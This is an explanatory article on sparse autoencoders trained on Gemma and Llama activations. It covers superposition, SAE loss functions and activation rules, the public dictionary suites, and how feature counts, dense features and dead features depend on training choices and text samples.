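# Sparse autoencoder features in open language models: coverage, dead features and what feature counts can show

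## How sparse autoencoders split the activations of Gemma and Llama into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active "features", picked from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs on language models because the raw activity is unlabelled numbers, while an SAE feature often responds to something a person can recognise, such as French text or the wording of email scams. Training a full set of these dictionaries takes a lot of computing power, but since 2024 anyone has been able to download ready-made ones for two families of open language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, run a text through them and count which features fire. Whether such a count can show how many things the model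 represents, or that it treats two kinds of text differently, depends on what an SAE feature is, and therefore on how people make SAEs.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers per token, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer adds to the vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) step works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the next token.

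The vectors at any one point in this process are the model's activations there. Each SAE is trained on activations from one such point, so an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is of no use at layer 30 or in another model. Early layers can pass information to later ones only through the residual stream, and most early SAE work on larger models studied the residual stream at a single layer.

### Why expect a sparse code at all

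It would be convenient if each neuron in the model stood for one property of the text. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things instead. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions and therefore stores them in overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory, which starts from a simple model. Suppose there are d underlying features, properties such as "is written in French", and each has a value f that is zero unless the property is present. Each feature also has a direction w in a space of m dimensions, and the activation h is their weighted sum:

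h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, with d larger than m.

If d were no larger than m, all the directions could be perpendicular to one another, and a reading along each direction would measure only its own feature. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading along one picks up part of another, which is called interference. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.8, so a feature of strength 5 along the second direction produces a reading of 4 along the first, even on a token where the first feature is absent.

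Interference between features is tolerable when the features are sparse. If only a few are present on any one token, most of the possible collisions don't happen there, and a nonlinear readout can discard the small leftovers. In the smallest case in the survey, two features share a single dimension, where one pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. A readout that keeps only the positive part recovers the first feature, and one that keeps only the negative part recovers the second. Both go wrong only when the two features are present together. If each feature is independently present on a share p of tokens, they coincide on a share p², which shrinks much faster than p. For very rare features, the nonlinear readout recovers almost all the variance of both, whereas every linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained.

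The same gap appears in high dimensions. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as the square of the number of features active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a short list of directions that add up to the vector, can recover them with a number of dimensions proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. So if activations are sums of a few directions out of very many, searching for sparse codes is the natural way to decompose them.

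Superposition is still a hypothesis about models like Gemma. Toy networks do learn overlapping directions when their features are sparse, but the evidence in real models is less direct. Superposition predicts neurons that respond to several things, but Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular directions would also produce such neurons if they were rotated away from the neuron axes. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the first Gemma dictionaries, states that several lines of evidence suggest that a significant fraction of a language model's activations are sparse sums of meaningful directions, which leaves open whether the rest are.

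### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Nobody knows the underlying features of Gemma or their directions. Researchers have only the activations, and an SAE has to learn, from those alone, a set of directions that can rebuild them a few at a time. Write x for an activation with n numbers and M for the number of entries in the dictionary, which is much larger than n. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns x into M numbers, most of them zero:

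f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per dictionary entry, and multiplying it by x gives each entry a score for how strongly x points along that entry's row. The vector b_enc shifts the scores up or down. The function σ then sets most of them to zero. What survives is the list of active SAE features with their strengths. The decoder turns the list back into an activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

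Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one SAE feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a constant vector plus the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's strength. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, a study of SAE features for style and emotion, uses a dictionary of 131,072 features for each of its two models, or about 37 features per activation dimension in Gemma 2 9B and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

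Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small, over billions of activations. For the first Gemma dictionaries the loss was

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The training loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the real activation and the reconstructed one. The second is the number of active features on the token multiplied by a coefficient, λ. The average of that number over tokens is called L0. A higher λ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

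The SAE is trained without labels showing, for example, which texts are French, and this loss does not reward entries that a person could name. The loss also does not depend on what the language model later does with the vector, although McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that they fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries to keep the model's predictions close to the original as well. Researchers hope that sparsity will make the features interpretable. It often has, but each feature has to be tested.

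### Three ways to keep the list short

The SAE papers of 2023 used the ReLU function for σ, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They replaced the count in the loss with the sum of the activation strengths, known as the L1 penalty, because training by small steps requires a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, and a count jumps from one whole number to the next. The L1 penalty biases activations downwards. It depends on their strength as well as their number, so an SAE can lower its loss by making every active feature a little weaker than an accurate reconstruction requires. ReLU can also weaken strong activations. Because it cuts off at zero, the only way to set an entry's weak scores to zero is to shift all of its scores down, which reduces the strong ones by the same amount.

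TopK, from 2024, doesn't penalize strength. It keeps the K largest scores on each token and zeroes the rest. This fixes L0 in advance at the same value for every token, whether the token is a comma or the key term in a patent claim, so a TopK dictionary can't be used to compare how many features different texts activate per token. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than K features and others fewer.

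Google DeepMind's dictionaries use JumpReLU. Each SAE feature i has its own threshold θ_i, a positive number that training adjusts along with everything else:

σ(z) = z if z is above θ_i, and 0 otherwise.

JumpReLU leaves scores above the threshold unchanged, so the threshold determines whether a feature is active but does not alter its strength. The number of active features can also vary from token to token. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for this flexibility and because it gave a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than the alternatives.

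The thresholds are hard to learn because a tiny change to one leaves the list of active features unchanged for almost every token. The slope that training should follow is therefore zero nearly everywhere. The DeepMind team replaced it with an artificial slope (a "straight-through estimator"), calculated from scores that fall within a narrow band around the threshold. The team had to tune the width of this band, since too wide a band gives steady but biased estimates and an SAE that reconstructs less well than it could, while too narrow a band gives estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the list of active features never becomes short.

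For the second generation of Gemma dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues replaced the simple penalty per active feature with a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active features and a chosen target. This pushes the number up when it is too low and down when it is too high. They also penalized features that fire very often, and an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. With any of these methods, the people training the dictionary largely determine how many features are active on an average token when they choose λ, K or the target, so an L0 of 100 is little evidence of how many things Gemma represents at once.

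### A small example

A small example with two dimensions and three dictionary entries is enough to show the arithmetic. The activation is (4, 3.1), and the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), each of length 1. The encoder uses the same directions with no shifts, and every threshold is 4.5.

An entry's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation. The first entry scores 4, the second 3.1, and the third 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3.1 = 5.06. Only the third is above 4.5, so JumpReLU sets the other two to zero and passes 5.06 through. The decoder multiplies the third direction by 5.06, which gives (4.048, 3.036). One number has replaced two, with a squared error of 0.048² + 0.064² = 0.0064, which is tiny compared with the activation's squared length of 25.61.

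TopK with K = 1 gives the same answer here, because 5.06 is the largest score. ReLU gives a different answer because it silences the first two entries only if it shifts every entry down by 4.5. This reduces the third entry from 5.06 to 0.56 and shrinks the reconstruction to (0.448, 0.336). A trained ReLU SAE would find better weights than these, but it would still have to work around this shrinkage, which JumpReLU avoids.

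The first two entries can also describe this activation. If we lower their thresholds to 3 and raise the third to 6, the first two fire, at 4 and 3.1, and the third does not. The reconstruction is then exact, so the loss is 2λ, the penalty for two active features. The one-feature description has a loss of λ + 0.0064, which is lower whenever λ is above 0.0064. The L1 penalty is also lower for the single feature, since 5.06 is less than 4 + 3.1.

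### Why the entries are only candidates

Suppose the model had put two underlying features into that activation, "in French" at strength 4 along the first direction and "about law" at 3.1 along the second. The lower-loss code replaces both with a single feature that fires on French legal writing, and a person who browsed the texts that activate it could easily conclude that the model has a feature for French law. If the model really did have such a feature, plus a little noise, the activation and the SAE's output would be the same, so we couldn't tell the two cases apart from the vector.

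Other tokens help to some extent to separate the two properties. If French and law occur in all proportions across the training text, a single combined entry will often fit badly, and the loss will favour separate ones. When properties nearly always occur together, the text provides much less basis for separating them. SAEs trained on toy models have merged independent features into spurious compounds because this increases sparsity, and McDougall and colleagues list it as an open problem whether SAEs on real models do the same.

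A second ambiguity can arise without correlated properties. One entry with direction (1, 0) can rebuild an activation of (10, 0) at strength 10. So can two entries with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 6.25, because their sideways parts cancel. If K is 2 or more, TopK allows both solutions and favors neither, since both have zero error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that this happens in real language models, where one direction can carry most of the variance in the activations. Each training run covered that direction with a different set of partly aligned features, and these were often the features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. A penalty on strength favors the single entry, because its strength is 10 while the pair's strengths add up to 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK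 training on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error barely changed. Two dictionaries can therefore have similar L0 and reconstruction error but contain different features.

Good scores on the usual tests are not conclusive evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

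Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and keep the word "feature" for the properties that the language model is supposed to represent. Earlier papers, some from the same team, had used one word for both. "SAE feature" is a good name for a learned dictionary entry, and "underlying feature" for the property inside the model that the entry may or may not capture. SAE features certainly exist and can be counted, but any argument from that count to a claim about Gemma or Llama has to infer underlying features from SAE features.

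### The public dictionaries

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in the summer of 2024. It contains more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features, and covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has SAEs at three places: the output of the attention step, the output of the MLP step, and the residual stream after both. The team used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

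The figure of 30 million features measures the size of the release and indicates very little about how many things Gemma represents. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three places in each, and each place has one dictionary of 16,384 entries and another of 131,072. That makes 252 dictionaries and about 18.6 million features for a single model. The two dictionaries at each place describe the same activations, and a property that persists through ten layers may have an entry at each layer. Lieberum and colleagues say that many of the features probably overlap. The release holds over 2,000 SAEs if versions with different L0 values are also counted.

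The team trained the SAEs on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. Training used 4 billion tokens for the narrowest dictionaries, 16 billion for those with about a million entries, and 8 billion for the rest. The team left out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Nearly all the SAEs are for the base models, which only continue text, but there are also SAEs for three layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

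Llama Scope, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University also published in 2024, applies the same idea to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It has 256 dictionaries, with four kinds at two widths for each of the 32 layers. Three of the kinds are SAEs at the same places as in Gemma Scope. The fourth is the transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but takes the input of the MLP step and predicts its output, so its features describe what the step computes.

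Gemma Scope and Llama Scope differ in their activation thresholds and decoder lengths, which affects comparisons between their feature activations. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the Llama Scope SAE at layer 15 as a TopK dictionary with K = 50. The downloadable version uses a threshold instead, and *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports one threshold shared by all features in each of the two dictionaries at that layer, about 0.33 for the wide one and 0.36 for the narrow one. In Gemma Scope, each feature has its own threshold and every decoder direction has length 1, while the lengths in the Llama Scope dictionary range from 0.87 to 2.14. An activation of 3 therefore always adds a vector of length 3 in Gemma Scope, but in Llama Scope the vector's length can be anywhere from about 2.6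 to 6.4. Some loading code rescales the Llama Scope directions to length 1, which changes the activation strength recorded for the same feature on the same token.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 entries, and four layers in each model have a wider range of sizes, up to a million entries for the residual stream. The suite also has transcoders for every layer, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers.

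Gemma Scope 2 covers the chat models as fully as the base models. McDougall and colleagues first trained SAEs on each base model, using text similar to Gemma 3's pretraining data. They then continued training on conversations. The user prompts came from the public datasets OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the corresponding Gemma model generated the replies.

The new suite also uses Matryoshka training, which trains nested parts of the dictionary, from a small first part up to the whole, to each reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages early entries to capture common, general properties, and it makes general features less likely to stay inactive when a more specific feature activates instead.

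### Newer and larger models

Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation lists SAEs only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The current generation, Gemma 4, comes in five sizes (E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B A4B and 31B) and has no official SAEs listed there. In May 2026, *BioRefusalAudit*, a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, had to train an SAE for Gemma 4 E2B from scratch for this reason.

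Independent researchers have filled part of this gap. Decode Research and David Chanin have published Matryoshka SAEs for several sizes of Gemma 4. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* includes a dictionary of 131,000 features for layer 30 of the largest model, and there are smaller dictionaries for E4B and E2B. Viv Shaw's *gemma-loupe* (2026) has one TopK dictionary for each of E2B's 35 layers. These were trained only on English text, which may limit their use for comparing languages.

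The largest Llama model with public SAEs appears to be Llama 3.3 70B. The interpretability company Goodfire released one for its layer 50 in January 2025, together with one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, their L0 values are 121 and 91, respectively, and the approach builds on earlier training with chat data from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The 70B model has an SAE for only one layer, while the 8B model has full coverage. No comparable suite seems to exist for Llama 4. The broadest recent release, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covers every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

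| Suite | Models and layers | Widths | L0 | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer; 27B, three layers; 9B chat, three layers | 16K to 1M | Several values per place | 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE; text like Gemma 1's pretraining data |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B base, all 32 layers | 32K and 128K | About 50 | SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text |
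| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat, every layer | 16K and 262K; up to 1M at four layers | Targets from 10 to 150 | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data; conversations for the chat versions |
| Decode Research (2026) | Gemma 4 E4B base, layers 7, 21 and 35 | 65K | About 100 | 1 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection |
| gemma-loupe (2026) | Gemma 4 E2B base, all 35 layers | 49K | 100 | 1 billion tokens of English web text |

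Most of these dictionaries come from base models, while most people use chat models. Researchers commonly apply base-model dictionaries to chat models, as the study of style and emotion features did with Llama Scope. This is often reasonable. Earlier DeepMind work had found that most features carry over, so McDougall and colleagues started their chat SAEs from the base ones.

Reusing a dictionary on another version of a model can also fail completely. Tawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it*, ran the three Decode Research dictionaries on the chat version of the same Gemma 4 model and measured explained variance, a score on which 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The scores on ordinary text were −1008, −268 and −69. At the worst of the three layers, the squared error was about a thousand times that of the constant guess.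 Continued training on about 25 million tokens from the chat model raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87. Before this training, the dictionaries would still have produced a list of active features for any text, and the list alone would not have revealed the problem.

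## When a feature is active, and how its activations are counted

SAE feature i is active on a token when f_i(x), the number that the encoder passes to the decoder, is greater than zero. But encoders differ in which scores they set to zero, and many researchers add a cut-off of their own, so two people can run the same text through the same model and report different lists of active features.

### What makes a feature active

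Under JumpReLU, a feature is active when its score exceeds its own threshold θ_i, regardless of other features' scores. Under TopK, a feature is active when its score is positive and among the K largest on that token. Suppose K = 50 and a feature has a score of 3 on two tokens. If the 50th largest score is 2.8 on the first token and 3.2 on the second, the feature is active only on the first, although the model's activation has the same component along the feature's encoder row on both tokens.

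This dependence on other features is one reason He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, replaced the TopK ranking with a threshold after training. They chose the threshold so that tokens of training text have 50 active features on average, though an individual token can have more or fewer.

Analysts often set their own cut-off for calling a feature active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study of how language models write and score automatic labels, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) count a feature as active if its highest activation in a collection of texts exceeds a fixed number. They use 0.1 for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 100 for the larger Apertus-8B. This test covers a whole corpus, whereas the JumpReLU and TopK rules apply to a single token.

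The thousandfold gap between the two cut-offs reflects the different scales of activations in the two models. Lieberum and colleagues report that the lengths of raw activation vectors can also differ by orders of magnitude between layers and places within a model, so they rescaled the vectors for training and reversed the rescaling in the finished SAEs. An activation of 5 may therefore be strong at one layer of Gemma and negligible at another. Some Llama Scope loading code also rescales activations, which can move a feature over a cut-off. For example, if a feature's decoder direction has length 2, an activation of 0.6 becomes 1.2, which passes a cut-off of 1.

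### From tokens to texts

SAEs work on one token at a time, while most questions are about prompts or documents, so the analyst has to combine the tokens somehow. Take an invented example, the sentence "The court denied the appeal.", with a special token in front that marks the start of the text. Four invented SAE features have these activations:

| Token | Legal terms | Articles | Refusal | Sentence end |
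|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start marker) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| The | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| court | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| denied | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| the | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| appeal | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| . | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Excluding the start marker for now, the six remaining tokens have 10 nonzero activations, or 1.67 active features per token. All four features are active at least once in the sentence, but only two, "legal terms" and "sentence end", are active on the last token. Counting only the last token is reasonable because attention can carry information to it from the whole text, but here that count would leave out the refusal feature.

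A cut-off changes the result again, and its effect depends on how the analyst pools the tokens. If we take each feature's maximum over the sentence and require more than 5, three features remain, with maxima of 9, 6 and 7. If we take the mean and require more than 2, only "legal terms" remains, at 4.33, since the other means are 1.83, 1.33 and 0.67. Using the maximum favours features that respond strongly to a single word, while using the mean favours features that stay active through a text. An on/off count ignores strength, so the 2 on "the" counts the same as the 9 on "court", and "articles" and "refusal" rank equally, at two tokens each.

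Adding the start marker back raises the mean activation of "refusal" from 1.33 to 4.71 and lowers that of "legal terms" to 3.71. This one token, which contains no text, changes which feature has the higher mean in the sentence.

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope left start and end markers out of SAE training, so their dictionaries have not learned to reconstruct the activations at those tokens, and the features that fire there are hard to interpret. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope also left out the fixed wording that opens the user's turn, where activation vectors have much larger norms than in ordinary text. This wording is the same in every conversation, so an analyst who includes it adds the same features to every prompt, which makes any two sets of prompts look more alike than they are.

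Text length affects any count of features that fire at least once in a text. If a feature has a 0.3% chance of firing on each token, independently of the others, the chance that it fires at least once in n tokens is 1 − 0.997ⁿ, which is 26% for 100 tokens and 95% for 1,000. Real activations tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, but a longer text still usually activates more distinct features than a short one on the same subject.

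### Why firing frequencies add up to L0

A feature's firing frequency is the share of tokens in a sample on which it is active. Take N tokens and a dictionary of M features, and let a_it be 1 if feature i is active on token t and 0 if it is not. The frequency of feature i is

p_i = (a_i1 + a_i2 + … + a_iN) / N.

To add up the frequencies of all M features, we count every 1 in the whole table of features and tokens and divide by N. We can also count the same 1s token by token. Each token then contributes its number of active features, and dividing the total by N gives the average of that number, which is L0:

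p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M = L0.

In the invented sentence, without the start marker, the four frequencies are 5/6, 2/6, 2/6 and 1/6. They add up to 10/6, the same 1.67 as before. The identity holds for any SAE and any sample, as long as both sides use the same tokens and the same rule for "active".

The average frequency is therefore L0 divided by the width of the dictionary. At an L0 of 50, it is 0.31% for 16,384 features, 0.038% for 131,072 and 0.0048% for 1,048,576. An average feature fires about once in 330 tokens in the smallest of these dictionaries and once in 21,000 in the largest. At the same L0, a wider dictionary always has a lower average frequency, so the lower frequency is not evidence that its features represent rarer concepts.

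The identity also limits how many features can be frequently active. If L0 is 50, fewer than 500 features can be active on more than 10% of tokens, because 500 × 0.1 is already 50. He and colleagues aimed to keep such features below 2% of each Llama Scope dictionary. Fixing K at 50 guaranteed this, whatever the features responded to, because 500 features are only 1.5% of their narrower dictionaries, which have 32,768 features, and 0.4% of the wider ones.

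### Whether more active features on a token mean anything

TopK fixes the number of active features per token in advance, so the number can vary between tokens only under a rule such as JumpReLU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents JumpReLU SAEs for Qwen3 chat models, describes this variation as adaptive. A difference in the number of active features between two tokens could indeed reflect something in the model.

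It could also have other causes. In Gemma Scope 2, the squared penalty that McDougall and colleagues used itself discourages such differences. If T is the target number of active features, the squared gap, averaged over tokens, has two parts:

average of (number active − T)² = (L0 − T)² + variance of the number active.

Gemma Scope 2's loss is lower when all tokens have similar numbers of active features, even if L0 is exactly on target. The number of active features may therefore vary less between tokens in Gemma Scope 2 than in a dictionary trained on the same model with the first Gemma Scope loss, which adds the same penalty λ for every active feature.

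A token may also have more active features just because its activation vector is longer, even if the vector's direction is the same. JumpReLU thresholds are fixed, and doubling the vector doubles every score if we ignore the encoder's biases, so more scores exceed their thresholds.

In Llama Scope, a token's position in the text affected how many features were active. Llama Scope trained its SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 long documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. L0, the average number of active features per token, rose from 50 to 55. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data. A comparison of long reports with short messages could therefore show 10% more active features per token in the reports because of their length alone.

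### How often features fire in practice

Lieberum and colleagues measured how often features fired over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 20 million tokens. They used dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths from 16,384 to 524,288 and an L0 of about 50. As the width grew, the peak of the histogram and most of the features moved towards lower frequencies, in line with the falling average frequency, but a cluster of extremely frequent features remained.

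*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, had earlier compared types of SAE on the same model. It counted activations over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in dictionaries of about 131,000 features. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on more than 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, an older design that decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. At a threshold of 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent features as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more where L0 was high. A Gated SAE with shared weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, but the two are trained with different losses. The number of very frequent features thus seems to depend on the loss as well as on Gemma.

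Even in the dictionaries with the highest L0, under 0.06% of features were active on more than 10% of tokens, which is at most 78 features out of 131,072. These features make up a much larger share of the active features on an average token than of the dictionary. By the identity above, 78 features that were each active on just over 10% of tokens would account for about 8 of the active features on an average token, and more if their frequencies were higher.

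For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. The aggressive version of their penalty on frequent features left the histogram empty above 10%, so that gap is not evidence of a difference between Gemma 3 and Gemma 2.

### Dense features: defects or real signals

Researchers disagree about whether to remove dense features, those active on more than 10% of tokens. One reason to remove them is interpretability. If a feature fires on a third of all tokens, its activating examples have little obvious in common, and He and colleagues expect dictionaries with too many such features to be hard to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the prevalence of dense features as a limitation of JumpReLU and suggest changing the loss to reduce it. When McDougall and colleagues asked a language model to explain features of Gemma 3 1B and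 then predict which texts would activate them, features that were active more often scored slightly lower.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace its dense features span, which is the set of all vectors that combinations of their directions can produce. They then removed the part of every activation that lies in this subspace and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace of an equally large set of ordinary features, dense features still appeared. The results were similar at two dictionary widths. The number of dense features levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 training steps, and longer training did not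 reduce it.

The experiment is good evidence that dense features arise from something in the model's activations. It does not show that each dense feature corresponds to one underlying feature, and the geometry suggests that many do not. An SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, so representing a quantity that varies in both directions along a line takes two SAE features pointing opposite ways. To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of two features' encoder rows by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Exactly opposite features have a similarity of −1 on both measures, which gives a product of 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a product above 0.9. A count of SAE features may therefore count a single quantity in the model twice.

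Some dense features have identifiable roles. Several track how far a token is from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. Position matters for almost every prediction, so it makes sense that these features are dense. In the last layer, 21 dense features, a fifth of the layer's total, raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks the entropy of the model's output, which measures how spread out its prediction is over possible next tokens. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair, the entropy fell, but it fell much less when they also froze the scaling in the normalisation step that follows. This is causal evidence that the model uses the pair's direction to adjust its confidence.

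Counts across documents are harder to interpret for another group of features. At layer 12, one pair of opposite features seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a second language model which feature's activating passages each continuation resembled. For this pair, the second model could not tell in 4% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may mark whichever topic is current, without a fixed meaning. Adding up its activations over many documents would then combine tokens about unrelated subjects. The experiment does not rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

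The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense features they found, and they studied what those features mean mainly in one model, with one dictionary per layer. They suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Dense features are also active together so often that an SAE can rebuild their joint contribution from many different sets of directions, which may not match the ones the model uses.

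Activations contain dense signals, but a dense SAE feature can still describe one poorly. Penalizing dense features changes the dictionary but leaves the signal in the model, so the SAE has to spread it over less frequent features or leave it in the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned that JumpReLU SAEs might lose their accuracy advantage over Gated SAEs if they had to do without dense features. Gated SAEs have fewer of them and reconstruct less accurately at the same L0. When counting active features, it is safer to keep dense features in the dictionary and report results with and without them, because features that follow position or sentence structure will add to the total for nearly any text.

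### The same features on different corpora

The choice of texts affects which features appear active, even when the model, dictionary and cut-off stay the same. van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 SAE features from Pythia-160M and 2,000 from Apertus-8B and tested whether they were active in four collections: the Pile (on which both SAEs had been trained), cleaned web text from C4, Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. They used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each collection. The table shows how many of the sampled features were active in at least one sequence from each collection, and how many were active in at least ten.

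| Collection | Pythia-160M, one sequence | Pythia-160M, ten sequences | Apertus-8B, one sequence | Apertus-8B, ten sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 258 | 143 | 244 | 130 |
| C4 | 236 | 134 | 244 | 130 |
| Wikipedia | 215 | 131 | 234 | 128 |
| Code | 223 | 133 | 221 | 128 |
| All four | 190 | 121 | 189 | 128 |
| Any of the four | 258 | 143 | 264 | 130 |

All 258 Pythia features that were active on any collection were active on the Pile. A count made on Wikipedia alone would have listed 43 of them as inactive, and only 190 were active on all four collections. The ten-sequence requirement removes about half of the features, but it raises the share active on all four collections from 74% to 85% for Pythia and from 72% to 98% for Apertus.

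Some of the missing features probably respond to material that a collection lacks. A feature for legal citations, for example, might never fire on code. Others may be rare. Each sample has at most 320,000 tokens, so a feature that fires once in a few hundred thousand tokens can easily be absent from one sample and appear in the next. The table can't separate these explanations, though a second sample from the same collection would help. Chance may well account for some of the 22-feature gap between the Pile and C4, since both consist largely of general text. The short sequences also limit which features can fire, because a feature that needs hundreds of tokens of context can't fire in a sequence of 32 tokens.

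The losses would differ for Gemma and Llama, but their features' firing frequencies depend on the sample in the same way. Lieberum and colleagues drew their 20 million tokens from the distribution of Gemma 1's pretraining data, which is mostly English, so their histograms are a poor guide to how often the same features fire on Finnish or Chinese text.

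## Dead features: what they are, why they arise and how many there are

A dead feature is an SAE feature that is never active on a stated sample of tokens, so whether a feature is dead depends on the sample. Some of the Pythia features that van der Ben and colleagues studied, for example, were inactive on Wikipedia but active on the Pile. Some dead features can never fire on any input, but a count of zero can't distinguish them from features that would fire on other text.

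### What a count of zero can mean

A feature may be silent because no input to the model can push its score above the threshold. It may also fire so rarely that the sample contains no case, or fire often but only on material that the sample lacks, such as Finnish or tax tables. Adding text from the same source will eventually make a rare feature fire, but more English text won't do the same for a Finnish feature.

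Neither a sample nor the SAE's weights can prove that a feature is unable to fire. A long enough vector pointing along the feature's encoder row will always give the feature a high score. Whether the feature can fire therefore depends on whether the language model ever produces such a vector, and nobody can list all the vectors that Gemma can produce.

We can at least say how rare a silent feature must be. If a feature fires on a share p of tokens, independently from token to token, the chance that it never fires in N tokens is

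(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

A feature that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of not firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens. Out of 1,000 such features, about 370 would look dead. In a sample of a million tokens, probably none would.

The same formula gives an upper bound on how often a feature fires. Setting e^(−pN), the chance of no firings in N tokens, to 0.05 gives p = 2.996/N. If a feature never fires in N tokens, we can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any frequency above about 3/N. This is known as the rule of three. The limit is about one firing in 33,000 tokens for a sample of 100,000 tokens, and one in 3.3 million for a sample of 10 million.

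These limits are too strict for real text, because tokens from the same document are not independent. Suppose a feature responds to a subject that comes up in one in 1,000 documents, and fires on 10 of the 1,000 tokens in such a document. Its frequency is again one in 100,000. But a sample of 100,000 tokens contains only 100 documents, and the chance that none of them is on the subject is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, instead of 37%. It is safer to apply the rule of three to documents rather than to tokens. A feature that is silent in 100 documents could still fire in up to 3% of all documents. At 10 tokens per document, the limit on its frequency is then ten times higher than 3/N.

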